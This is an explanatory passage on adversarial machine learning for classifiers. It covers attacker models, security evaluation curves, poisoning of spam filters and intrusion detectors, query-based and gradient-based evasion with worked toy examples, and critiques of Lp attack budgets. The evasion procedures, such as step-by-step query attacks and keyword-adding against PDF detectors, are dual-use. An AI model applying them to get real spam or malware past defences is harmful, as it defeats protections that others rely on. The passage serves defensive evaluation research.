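Testing with perfect knowledge gives a worst case if the designer has the attacker's goal and capability right and the simulated attack is the best one possible. A real attacker who knows less should then do no more damage. The simulated attack on the spam filter is the best possible, because going through the weights in order finds the exact minimum. More complicated classifiers have no such shortcut, so Biggio and colleagues use gradient descent, which changes the input in small steps that lower the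 score. It can get stuck where every small step raises the score although a much lower score exists elsewhere, and then the classifier looks safer than it is. Assuming perfect knowledge can also be too pessimistic, as Biggio and colleagues acknowledge.

An attacker with limited knowledge typically knows the features and the learning algorithm but not the training data or the weights. They collect data from a similar source, perhaps label them by watching what the real classifier does, and train a surrogate. They then work out an attack on the surrogate and use it on the real classifier. An inaccurate surrogate can still be useful. For example, the attack on the toy filter depends only on the signs of the weights and their order of size. A spammer whose surrogate had weights of +1.4, +1.1, +0.3, −0.6 and −0.8 would make the same changes as one who knew the true weights, although every estimate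 is at least a quarter too small. In experiments with support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues found that attackers could reliably evade the real classifier this way. Attackers can train a different kind of classifier as the surrogate if they don't know the algorithm, or if they know it but find the attack on it too hard to calculate.

In a zero-knowledge attack, the attacker can only send queries and see the answers. Biggio and Roli think the name overstates the attacker's ignorance. Someone attacking a program that recognises animals knows that it was trained on pictures of animals and that its features are pixels. Someone attacking a malware detector needs some idea of which features it uses. If it classifies programs by what they do when they run, adding code that never runs will make no difference.

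Zero-knowledge tests come closest to simulating the real phishers whom Apruzzese and colleagues studied, who relied on guesswork and what they knew about phishing. But these tests rely on security by obscurity, so, as Biggio and colleagues note, researchers often assume that the attacker knows at least the features and the learning algorithm. Biggio and colleagues also advise repeating the evaluation at different levels of attacker knowledge, which covers more attackers and shows the designer how much of the classifier's apparent security comes from secrecy. If a filter blocks 90% of the spam from a zero-knowledge attacker but 20% from one who knows everything, the designer should worry that details of the filter will leak.

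### What the framework leaves open

Biggio and colleagues consider two limits intrinsic to their approach, one of which is that the results depend on the data. A test with 205 malicious packets shows how the detector copes with those intrusions, and a different collection might give a different result. Results proved from a mathematical model of the problem and the attacker would not depend on a particular sample, but the researchers point out that a full model may be very difficult to develop for real applications.

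The other limit is that a framework meant for every application can give only high-level guidance on how to build the attacks. It covers how to use a pool of manipulated items but not how to make convincing ones. Making them is easy for word counts, because the designer can change the features directly without writing any emails. For biometrics it is hard enough that Biggio and colleagues assumed perfect fakes, which they conceded may be too pessimistic. Two designers could therefore start from the same adversary model, build attacks of very different quality, and reach opposite conclusions about the same classifier, with no way to tell from the four steps whose attacks were poor.

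The adversary model may also be wrong. The work on support vector machines acknowledges that preparing for a modelled attacker does not account for unknown or changing aspects of the real one. Designers can reduce this risk by simulating several attackers, but they can only simulate those they think of.

### NIST's taxonomy of attackers

Designers can get help with that from NIST AI 100-2, a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that catalogues attacks and suggests common terms for them. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks on predictive AI, which includes classifiers, by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

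Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers largely as Biggio and colleagues did. The attacker's goal is again to violate integrity, availability or privacy. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (everything) through gray-box to black-box (little or nothing), which roughly matches Biggio and colleagues' perfect, limited and zero knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box tests as a way to study the worst case, and they call black-box attacks the most practical because these need only the interface that ordinary users have. Their white-box category also includes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target.

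The capabilities have changed more. Vassilev and colleagues list six:

- control of training data;
- control of test data;
- control of the model's parameters;
- control of the source code;
- the ability to send queries;
- a limit on the attacker's control over the labels of training data.

A poisoner may be able to insert training items but not choose how the designer labels them. Control of parameters matters when several parties train a model together, because one of them can send malicious updates. Control of source code matters because developers often use open-source libraries that other people can modify. A designer who followed only the 2014 framework, which limits the attacker to manipulating data, would miss both kinds of control. Biggio and colleagues also count feedback from queries as something the attacker knows, while the NIST report treats sending queries as something the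 attacker can do.

In 2014 Biggio and colleagues wrote that attacks on a classifier's availability while it is in use were possible in some applications but not then of interest. Researchers have since developed one kind, energy-latency attacks, against neural networks for images and language. The NIST report lists these attacks, which require only the ability to send queries.

The NIST report has a separate classification for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. This classification adds the goal of misuse, meaning that the attacker wants to get around the owner's restrictions on the system's output. It also adds a capability called resource control, which lets an attacker change documents or web pages that the system will read while working. Neither classification includes a counterpart to the data model or the sampling steps, so a designer can use the report to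 choose which attackers to simulate but still has to decide how many items each attacker alters and build the test sets.

NIST is revising the taxonomy and released a draft in November 2026 under a new number, SP 2400-102, with comments invited until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft, by Hamin (2026), focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which can take actions as well as produce text. It still classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

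## What does a curve of performance against attack strength show?

Every simulated attack has a strength, such as the number of words a spammer may change, and designers rarely know how strong real attackers will be. Biggio and colleagues therefore repeat the test at increasing strengths and plot the classifier's performance against attack strength, calling the result a security evaluation curve. The curve's value at zero strength is the ordinary test result, and its slope shows how quickly performance falls as the attacker gets stronger.

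### Drawing the curve for the toy filter

The word-changing attack is greedy, meaning that at each step it makes the one change that lowers the score most. The table shows the attack's results on all five of the toy filter's spam messages.

| Spam message | No change | One change | Two changes | Changes needed to evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| viagra, free, click | 3.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2 |
| viagra, free | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2 |
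| viagra, click | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.7 | 1 |
| free, click | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.7 | 1 |
| free, regards | −0.7 | −2.2 | −3.2 | 0 |

The filter blocks messages that score zero or more, so it blocks four of the five with no attack, two when the spammer can change one word, and none when the spammer can change two. The curve falls from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.

The last column is enough to draw the curve, because at any strength the filter blocks exactly the messages that need more changes than the spammer can make. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends this shortcut for attacks that look for the smallest successful change. Other attacks do as much damage as they can within a fixed budget. For those, the designer can use binary search to look for the smallest successful budget for each item.

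SecML, a Python library, can draw such a curve. Its tutorial *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning models* does this for a classifier trained to sort points on a square into three classes. The classifier gets 99% of the test points right, but an attacker can fool it by moving points only a tenth of the square's side.

Curves are most useful for comparing classifiers. Suppose a second spam filter gives "viagra", "free" and "click" a weight of +1 each, gives "meeting" and "regards" −1 each, and has a bias of −0.5. It makes the same decisions as the toy filter on all ten original messages, so an ordinary test at this threshold cannot distinguish them, but they perform differently under attack.

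| Words the spammer may change | Spam blocked by the toy filter | Spam blocked by the rival filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The toy filter relies heavily on "viagra" and "free", and the greedy attack removes those words first. The rival filter spreads its weight evenly, so each change helps the spammer less.

### Choosing among eight spam filters

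Biggio and colleagues ran the same comparison on real mail. They took the first 20,000 messages, in order of arrival, from the TREC 2007 collection, which has 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam messages. They trained on the first 10,000 and tested on the next 10,000. This is closer to practice than a random split, because a filter in use is trained only on mail that arrived before the messages it classifies.

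They compared two methods of learning the weights, the support vector machine and logistic regression, which fits the weights so that the score can be converted into a probability that the message is spam. Both produce a weighted sum like the toy filter's. Training each method on the 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 most informative words gave eight filters.

They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates up to 10%, since a filter that blocks more legitimate mail than that is of little use. The largest possible value is 0.1. This partial area can fall to zero long before the full area does. After two changes per message, the toy filter's full area is still 0.52, but its partial area is 0. Any threshold that blocks some of the spam also blocks "free", one of the five legitimate messages, so the false positive rate is at least 20%.

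With no attack, the eight filters performed very similarly, so a designer relying on the ordinary test could have picked any of them. As the attacker changed more words, the filters' curves fell at very different rates, and all eight reached zero somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every attack strength. Biggio and colleagues recommend it because it loses no ordinary accuracy and forces the spammer to change more words.

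A larger vocabulary may help because it spreads the score over more words, as even weights did in the rival toy filter. But vocabulary size cannot be the whole explanation, since the support vector machine with the same 20,000 words did worse.

The gain is also limited. Few real spammers know every weight, as the simulated one did, but a spammer who can paste a paragraph of innocent words under an advert may not care whether evading the filter takes 30 words or 50. The curve helps the designer choose the best of the eight filters, but shows that none of them would stop a spammer who can add that many words.

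### Curves that cross

In the spam experiment, one filter was best at every attack strength, so the choice was easy. The choice is harder for the intrusion detector that Biggio and colleagues poisoned with shuffled packets.

The detector measures how alike two packets are with a function called a radial basis function kernel:

similarity(x, x′) = exp(−γ × (distance between x and x′)²).

The designer has to choose γ, which sets how fast similarity falls with distance. For two packets at a distance of 1, the similarity is 0.61 if γ is 0.5 and 0.99 if γ is 0.01. A packet looks normal if its combined similarity to the training packets is high enough.

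Biggio and colleagues compared these two settings, again using the partial area, as they raised the poisoned share of the training data from 0 to 50%. Without poison, γ = 0.5 was slightly better. It was already worse than γ = 0.01 when the poisoned share reached about 1%, and its performance kept falling. The detector with γ = 0.01 performed almost exactly as it had without an attack until the share passed 30%, and then declined only very slightly.

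The detectors respond differently to poisoning because they learn different shapes. With γ = 0.5, similarity fades so fast that the detector forms a separate peak around each training packet, including the poisoned ones. A later intrusion with the same byte frequencies as a poisoned packet lands on its peak and looks normal. With γ = 0.01, the peaks merge into one smooth hill over the bulk of the traffic, and the poisoned packets barely change it because they lie far from the rest. The narrow peaks follow the normal traffic more closely, which is why the detector with γ = 0.5 does better on clean data.

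The better setting depends on how many poisoned packets an attacker can insert. A 1% share means about 200 among 20,000 legitimate ones, and it seems anyone who can send requests to a public web server could easily insert that many. Biggio and colleagues therefore advise giving up a little accuracy for a large gain in security, unless the designer thinks nobody could insert more than 1%.

The exact crossing point is less reliable than the fact that the curves cross. The simulated poison matched the later intrusions exactly, and an intruder who had to guess might need more than 1% poison. The experiment also tested only two values of γ, chosen to make the contrast clear, and a value between them might have done well at both low and high attack strengths.

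When two curves cross, a designer can choose between the detectors by estimating how likely an attack is. Suppose detector A performs better by d when there is no attack, and detector B, the more secure one, performs better by D under the expected attack. B is better on average if the probability of an attack is more than d / (d + D). If d is 0.002 and D is 0.018, B is better when an attack is more than 10% likely. This treats a point of performance as equally valuable in both situations, which probably understates the case for security, because the intrusions that a poisoned detector misses are the ones someone planned.

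### Earlier curves for poisoned filters

Security researchers had drawn such curves before Biggio and colleagues proposed a general framework for them. Nelson and colleagues plotted how much legitimate mail the SpamBayes filter misclassified as the attacker's share of the training mail rose from 0.1% to 10%. The training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam. The attacker sent emails full of ordinary words, and the victim used those emails as examples of spam. The filter then treated each of those words as evidence of spam when it appeared in a legitimate message.

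Each of three word lists has its own curve: an English dictionary of 98,568 words, the 90,000 most common words in postings to Usenet (an early system of online discussion groups), and an ideal list of every word that could occur. No real attacker could send the ideal list, but it shows the worst case. It soon made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam. The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training mail, the Usenet list caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

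How alarming a curve looks depends partly on whether its horizontal axis counts messages or words. When the Usenet attack made up 2% of the messages, it contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original training mail together. A defender who checked message lengths might notice it immediately.

The vertical axis can mislead too, if it shows errors on only one kind of mail. Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that reset the filter's thresholds to suit the poisoned data. SpamBayes labels a message "unsure" when it cannot decide whether it is spam. With the defence, it never labelled legitimate mail as spam and labelled only a moderate amount of it unsure, so the curve for legitimate mail improved greatly. But it labelled almost all spam unsure, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the mail. A designer who plotted only the curve for legitimate mail would have thought that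 the defence worked.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied how to poison, and how to defend, a detector of unusual traffic in large computer networks. An attacker can poison such a detector in one burst of extra traffic or a little at a time over several retrainings. The gradual attack needs far less extra traffic and only moderately more time. A curve of performance against the volume of extra traffic would therefore depend on how long the designer lets the attack run, so the designer has to state the attack's duration as well as its volume.

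### One point or the whole curve?

Drawing a curve takes more work than testing at one strength, and researchers who study image classifiers have often reported a single point, usually the number of pictures a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested how much such a point leaves out by running 15 attacks on 16 classifiers, most of which had some defence. They plotted accuracy against the size of the permitted change and, with that size fixed, against the attacker's effort, measured in calculation steps or queries. The second kind of curve distinguishes a defence that fails after 10 steps from one that lasts for 100, even if accuracy eventually falls to zero for both.

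The best defences in the study came from adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training data. Two versions, PGD-AT and TRADES, show why a single point on the curve can be misleading. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the usual test allows changes of 8/255, or about 0.03. Against a standard attack of that size, TRADES labelled 56.8% of pictures correctly and PGD-AT 48.3%. TRADES was still ahead at 0.05, but PGD-AT was ahead at 0.15. The median change needed to fool each classifier would not have revealed this, because it was also higher for TRADES (0.037 against 0.030).

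Dong and colleagues concluded that researchers should report results mainly as curves. Their example is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A change of 0.15 is about 38 of the 255 steps between black and white, far more than the usual test allows. A designer worried only about small changes would still choose TRADES. The curve matters when the designer does not know how large the changes will be, as is normal in security.

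Some later work has followed the advice. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) plots accuracy against the size of the change, and finds the smallest successful change for each picture by the same halving search. The best-known ranking, RobustBench, still orders defences by their accuracy at one fixed size of change, although guidelines have long recommended the full curve, according to *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026).

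Scionis and colleagues measured how much the ranking of classifiers depends on the size of change the attacker may make. They ranked 20 defended classifiers at ten sizes of change on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they measured size by straight-line distance, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, they measured size by the largest change to any pixel, and all ten classifiers they ranked moved by at least two places.

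Some of these changes in rank probably reflect small differences in accuracy. At the standard attack size on CIFAR-10, six of the 20 defences had accuracies between 64.2% and 67.3%, so a shift of a few points could move a defence past five others. Still, a ranking that changes so easily is a poor guide to which defence to deploy.

Scionis and colleagues rank defences without choosing an attack size by comparing the areas under the defences' curves. The area equals the average size of the smallest change that fools the classifier, counting zero for items it already gets wrong. The toy filter's five messages need 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 changes, an average of 1.2, while the rival filter's need 3, 2, 2, 2 and 0, an average of 1.8.

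Because the area under a curve is a single number, it can hide a crossing between two curves, just as a single point can. Of two defences with equal areas, one may be stronger against small changes and the other against large ones. Scionis and colleagues make the same point, and advise practitioners to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

### An upper estimate of security

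A security evaluation curve shows only how a classifier performed against the simulated attacks, so a poor attack can make any classifier look more secure than it is. Suppose the designer of the toy filter simulates a spammer who removes words in alphabetical order, starting with "click". The score of the message "viagra, free, click" then falls from 3.0 to 2.5, 1.0 and finally −1.0, so it needs three changes instead of two to get past the filter. The five messages need 3, 2, 2, 2 and 0 changes, the same numbers as for the rival filter under the best attack. The two filters therefore have identical curves, even though the rival is harder to evade.

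A simulated attack can miss a small change that would have worked, but any successful change it finds is one the adversary could make. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true curve for the stated adversary model, and a better attack can only lower it. The two curves are the same for the greedy attack on filters that add up weights, but for neural networks the gap is unknown.

One defence that Dong and colleagues tested adds random noise inside the network, so the same picture can get a different score each time. Its accuracy was 86.1% with no attack, and 79.7% and 78.7% under two attacks that only query the classifier. A third query-only attack cut its accuracy to 48.6%, and an attack that used the network's gradients cut it to 23.5%. Dong and colleagues think that the randomness confused the weaker attacks. Many defences have seemed strong because they were tested with such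 attacks.

Designers can run two simple checks for some of these failures. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change could replace a picture with one of something else entirely, so every classifier should fail eventually. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends extending the horizontal axis until accuracy reaches 0%. If an unlimited attack does not reduce accuracy to 0%, someone has applied it incorrectly. A curve that rises at some point also suggests a faulty attack, because a stronger attacker could always have used the weaker attack. A poor attack can still pass both checks. The alphabetical spammer's curve, for example, never rises and reaches zero at three words.

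Another remedy is to run several attacks and keep the most damaging result for each item. Scionis and colleagues do this with selected sets of attacks that use up to 12,000 calculations per picture, and compare them with AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind RobustBench. For one ImageNet classifier, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3% under the standard limit on straight-line distance, while their set reduced it to 15.5%. When the limit was instead on the largest change to any pixel, AutoAttack was about as strong as their sets, and sometimes slightly stronger.

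Because more effort can only lower a curve, a test that takes little computation is sometimes enough to reject a defence. Scionis and colleagues describe a new classifier whose curve, after 4,000 calculations per picture, already lies entirely below that of an established one after 12,000. More attacks from the same set cannot reverse this result, but an attack from outside the set might lower the established classifier's curve too. Their set contains only attacks that use gradients, and they acknowledge that it does not faithfully test defences that hide their gradients or include parts without gradients.

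Even an exact curve covers only the kind of change measured on its horizontal axis. The toy filter's curve for changed words is exact, but the designer could not have foreseen image spam from it, because image spam gets past the filter without disguising any words.

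## How is the strength of an attack measured?

The horizontal axis of a security evaluation curve shows attack strength, and the unit used determines which attackers the curve covers. For poisoning, the usual unit is the share of training data that the attacker controls. For evasion, researchers first used costs that a spammer might recognise, such as lost sales. Later they used mathematical distances, which are easier to calculate with but harder to connect to what an attacker cares about.

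### Costs and queries

In the game that Dalvi and colleagues studied, the price of each change and the spammer's earnings per message determine the strength of the attack. They also determine which messages the spammer will leave unchanged. In the toy filter, the most that any added word lowers the score is 1.2, for "regards". If each added word costs 1 and a message earns the spammer only 2, the spammer can add at most two words, which lower the score by at most 2.4. The message "viagra, free, click" scores 3.0, so it is not worth disguising.

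These costs are hard to determine. Dalvi and colleagues chose theirs for the experiment, and their theory assumes that the designer and the spammer know each other's costs. They acknowledge that this is unlikely in practice but think each side can usually make a rough guess.

In 2005, Lowd and Meek added a second limit, the number of queries. Their attacker does not know the filter's weights and can only send messages and see whether the filter blocks them. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. The cost of sending x in place of the ideal spam message xᵃ is

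a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name would cost more than removing most other words. With uniform costs, every aᵢ is 1 and the total is the number of words added or obscured. Lowd and Meek asked how many queries the attacker needs to find the cheapest message that gets through, or one that costs at most a fixed multiple of the cheapest.

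For classifiers that add up weights, with features that can take any value, the attacker can proceed in four steps:

1. Change the blocked message into the other one, one feature at a time, until the filter's answer flips. The last feature changed must have some weight.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message only just gets through.
3. Move the feature one unit further, so that the message gets through by a known margin. Then change each of the other features in turn until the filter blocks the message again. A feature with twice the weight has to move half as far.
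4. Go back to the ideal spam message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the filter lets the message through.

Because the score is a sum, the attacker needs to change only the feature that lowers it most per unit of cost. Suppose a unit change to "viagra" costs 3 and a unit change to any other word costs 1. Changing "viagra" then lowers the score by 0.67 per unit of cost, and changing "free" lowers it by 1.5. Lowering a score of 3.0 to zero would cost 4.5 by changing "viagra" but only 2 by changing "free". Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets as close to the minimum cost as the attacker likes, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

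A real word is either present or absent, so a spammer can change the most effective word only once. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's answer is then NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always works. If every change counts equally, though, the attacker can find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without learning all the weights. The attacker starts from a message that gets through and lists its differences from the ideal spam. The attacker then repeatedly undoes one difference, or replaces two with a new one, and keeps the change if the resulting message still gets through.

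For example, a spammer who wants to send "viagra, free, click" might start from the legitimate message "meeting", which differs from it in four words. Restoring "free" gives a message that scores −0.5 and gets through, leaving three differences. The spammer can't undo any of these alone, but removing "free" makes it possible to restore "click" and drop "meeting". The resulting message, "click", also scores −0.5 and differs from the intended message in only two words, the minimum. The search never stops at more than twice the minimum. If the current disguise had that many changes, the best change in the shortest disguise would lower the score more than the two weakest changes in the current one, so the spammer could still replace those two with it.

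Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, also called logistic regression. The attacker guessed words from a dictionary or from a list of common words.

| Filter | Words the attacker could try | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
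| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 |

The shorter list cut the number of queries by about 90% but required changing a few more words, so an attacker can trade one kind of effort for the other. These medians leave out the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered, which were 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. Sending ten thousand test messages to one account unnoticed would also be hard. Lowd and Meek point out that they designed the method to be easy to analyse, and that an attacker who knows about spam could manage with far fewer queries. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result to a broader family of classifiers and shows that the attacker can find an evasion close to the smallest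 change needed without reconstructing the boundary between the classes.

### A distance limit for PDF malware

Counting changed words works for spam, and Biggio and colleagues used it in their test of eight filters. Other kinds of input need a more general measure. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) limits how far the attacker can move an item from the original to a distance d_max. The attacker lowers the classifier's score as far as possible within that limit. The paper leaves the choice of distance to the designer but advises that it should reflect the attacker's effort or cost.

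Biggio and colleagues' main test used malicious PDF files. The detector counts certain keywords in a file, each of which marks a type of embedded object. Removing an object may corrupt the file, but adding one is easy because the PDF format allows users to append a new version to an existing file. The researchers therefore allowed the counts only to rise, and measured distance by the number of keywords added. They trained and tested on 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, split at random five times, and varied the maximum number of added keywords from 0 to 50.

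The attack uses gradient descent and moves the file back to the edge of the budget whenever a step goes outside it. It stops when the score no longer falls. With the threshold set to block 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine. The attack kept adding the same keyword, usually "/Linearized", as Lowd and Meek's rule of changing only the best feature predicts when all costs are equal. An attacker who trained a surrogate on only 100 files did almost as well.

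Neural networks seemed much harder to evade, partly because of a weakness in the attack. A network's score can be almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient there is close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled the file towards regions where harmless files are common. With this term, the attack kept going and evaded the networks far more often within the same budgets. The term made the attack less successful against the linear classifier because it diverted the attack from a more direct route.

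*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits this work with being the first to show that attackers can evade learning algorithms by optimisation, before researchers found the same weakness in deep networks. Dalvi and colleagues arguably showed this earlier, in 2004, when they used integer programming to calculate a spammer's optimal changes. But their calculation was specific to naive Bayes, while gradient descent works on any classifier whose score changes smoothly.

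### Four ways to measure a change

The number of added keywords is one of a family of measures called Lp norms. If δ is the list of changes to each feature, then:

- L0 is the number of features that change at all;
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes;
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or straight-line distance;
- L-infinity is the largest absolute change to any one feature.

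An Lp budget limits the size of the attacker's change to an input, as measured by one of the Lp norms. If each feature records whether an email contains a particular word, replacing "viagra" with "regards" changes two features by 1 each, so the change has an L0 and L1 size of 2, an L2 size of 1.41 and an L-infinity size of 1. The L0 and L1 sizes are always equal when features are either 0 or 1, but they can differ when features can change by fractions.

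In a classifier that adds up weights, a change δ alters the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an attacker with a budget of ε can alter the score by at most ε times the dual norm of the weights. L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual. Dividing the score by the dual norm therefore gives the size of the smallest change that brings the score to the threshold of zero, and a slightly larger change gets the message through. The results for "viagra, free, click", which scores 3.0 in the toy filter, are as follows.

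| Norm of the change | Dual norm of the weights | Smallest change | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.0, the largest weight | 1.5 | "viagra" only |
| L2 | 2.99, the square root of 8.94 | 1.0 | every word, in proportion to its weight |
| L-infinity | 6.2, the sum of the absolute weights | 0.48 | every word, by the same amount |

The formula treats words as quantities that can take any value. The L1 attack lowers "viagra" from 1 to −0.5, which is meaningless for a word. If every value has to stay between 0 and 1, the attacker lowers "viagra" to 0 and "free" by 0.67, for a total of 1.67. The other two attacks already stay within this range. The range matters even more for an L0 budget, because changing one word is enough if its value is unrestricted, but two words have to change if values must stay between 0 and 1. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*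 (2026) makes a similar point about its theoretical results, where changing a single feature may be enough to cause many errors.

The numbers 1.5, 1.0 and 0.48 all describe the same message and the same filter, so they don't show that the L-infinity attack is three times as easy as the L1 attack. The choice of norm can even change which of two filters appears safer. The rival filter, whose weights are +1 and −1, gives "viagra, free" a score of 1.5, while the toy filter gives it 2.5.

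| Smallest change to "viagra, free" | Toy filter | Rival filter |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| L2 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| L-infinity | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The rival filter is harder to evade by the first measure and easier by the other two. Keeping the values between 0 and 1 changes the figures slightly but not the order.

General inequalities relate the norms only loosely. The L2 size of a change is at least its L-infinity size and at most √d times as large, where d is the number of features. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. A change with an L-infinity size of 8/255 can therefore have an L2 size anywhere from 0.03 to 1.74. A proof can cover this range by assuming the worst case, but that doesn't work for a designer comparing two measured results. In *DRIFT* (2025), a defended picture classifier got 74.7% of pictures right under an L-infinity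 budget of 4/255 and 74.1% under an L2 budget of 1.0, so the two budgets did about equal damage. Doubling the L-infinity budget lowered accuracy to 68.3%, while tripling the L2 budget lowered it only to 69.3%. The simulated attackers did not know about the defence, so all four figures are probably too high.

### Budgets for pictures

Research on deep networks took up these distances for a different reason, to understand how the networks work. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) expected that a tiny change to a picture would not alter a good network's answer. They searched for the smallest change, measured by L2 distance, that made the network give a chosen wrong label. They set no limit on its size in advance, and reported how large it had to be.

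On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the average change needed to fool a small network was 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the classifier still got half of them right. For AlexNet, a large network that recognises objects in photographs, the average was 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. The changed photographs looked the same as the originals, but the network labelled all the published examples as ostriches. Later research on pictures followed this work in starting from an item that the classifier gets right and counting a change as an attack because people can hardly see it.

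Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, switched to L-infinity and fixed the budget in advance. They argued that a classifier has no good reason to change its answer when every pixel has changed by less than the smallest difference the sensor can record. Digital pictures often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range.

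They also explained why such small changes do so much damage. If a classifier has n weights with an average absolute size of m, an attacker who changes every feature by ε can shift the score by εmn. In the toy filter, n is 5 and m is 1.24, so ε has to be 0.48 to reduce a score of 3.0 to zero. With 5,000 words of the same average weight, an ε of about 0.0005 would be enough. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to design a fast attack on neural networks that calculates the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%.

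The precision argument does not cover a budget of 0.25, which is about 64 of the 255 steps. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it separately. MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits after such changes. Their other budgets, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.007 for photographs, were on different scales. They had rescaled the CIFAR-10 pictures, and 0.007 was the size of one 8-bit step after the network's own conversion. Two L-infinity budgets are comparable only if the pixel values are on the same scale.

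In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner wrote separate attacks for the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms. With all three, they found that defensive distillation, which had held up against earlier attacks, gave little protection. A defence tested in only one norm may still fail against attacks measured in another. In 2017, Madry and colleagues trained a network specifically to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST. A year later nobody had broken it within that limit, but other researchers had already fooled it with small changes measured in other norms.

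### Do real attackers have such budgets?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined the rules shared by well over fifty papers on defences. Under these rules, the attacker receives a randomly chosen item and may change it by up to ε in some Lp norm. They argued that these rules fit hardly any real attack.

Real attackers usually choose what to send. Spammers make their pictures from scratch. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers want the stream to get through and will put up with obvious changes. A malware author cares only whether the program still works. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real system whose attackers would have to make their changes invisible, and found none. Even where invisibility would help, Lp norms measure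 it badly. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but is a large change in any Lp norm.

They also asked whether attackers would bother with small changes when easier methods exist. A common example in the papers was a stop sign altered to confuse self-driving cars. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Attackers can also submit unaltered items until the classifier gets one wrong. Many of the defended classifiers made more mistakes on ordinary pictures, which made this method easier.

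Gilmer and colleagues tested Madry's network against an attacker who has to keep a picture's content recognisable, using MNIST digits as a stand-in. When they changed only background pixels, well away from the ink, the network got every digit wrong. Drawing lines at random angles across a digit, without any knowledge of the network, produced an error after a median of six queries. Madry and colleagues had never claimed to withstand changes this large, so the result does not refute them. But it does mean that a score within an L-infinity budget of 0.3 is little use for predicting how the network would do against this attacker.

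Goodfellow, a co-author, replied that he agreed security work should imitate real conditions, but disagreed that more errors on ordinary test items necessarily make a classifier less secure. He thought it mattered more whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them, and reuse them against other models. The fast gradient attack finds such errors almost every time, although they occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pictures. He suggested choosing between models by how often attackers are likely to be present. In one comparison he had worked on, a defended model beat an undefended one only if attackers of the simulated kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. He also defended work on small changes as basic research that may help security later.

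Lp budgets also have a practical advantage. If a change is small enough, the right answer stays the same, so a program can score millions of altered pictures without asking anyone what they show. A more realistic rule, such as that the picture must still show the same person, needs a human judge or another classifier that an attacker might fool. Goodfellow and colleagues chose Lp budgets partly for this convenience, as a toy problem whose solution they hoped would carry over to others. But according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best defences as of 2018 were trained directly on the budget and did not seem to help against other kinds of attack.

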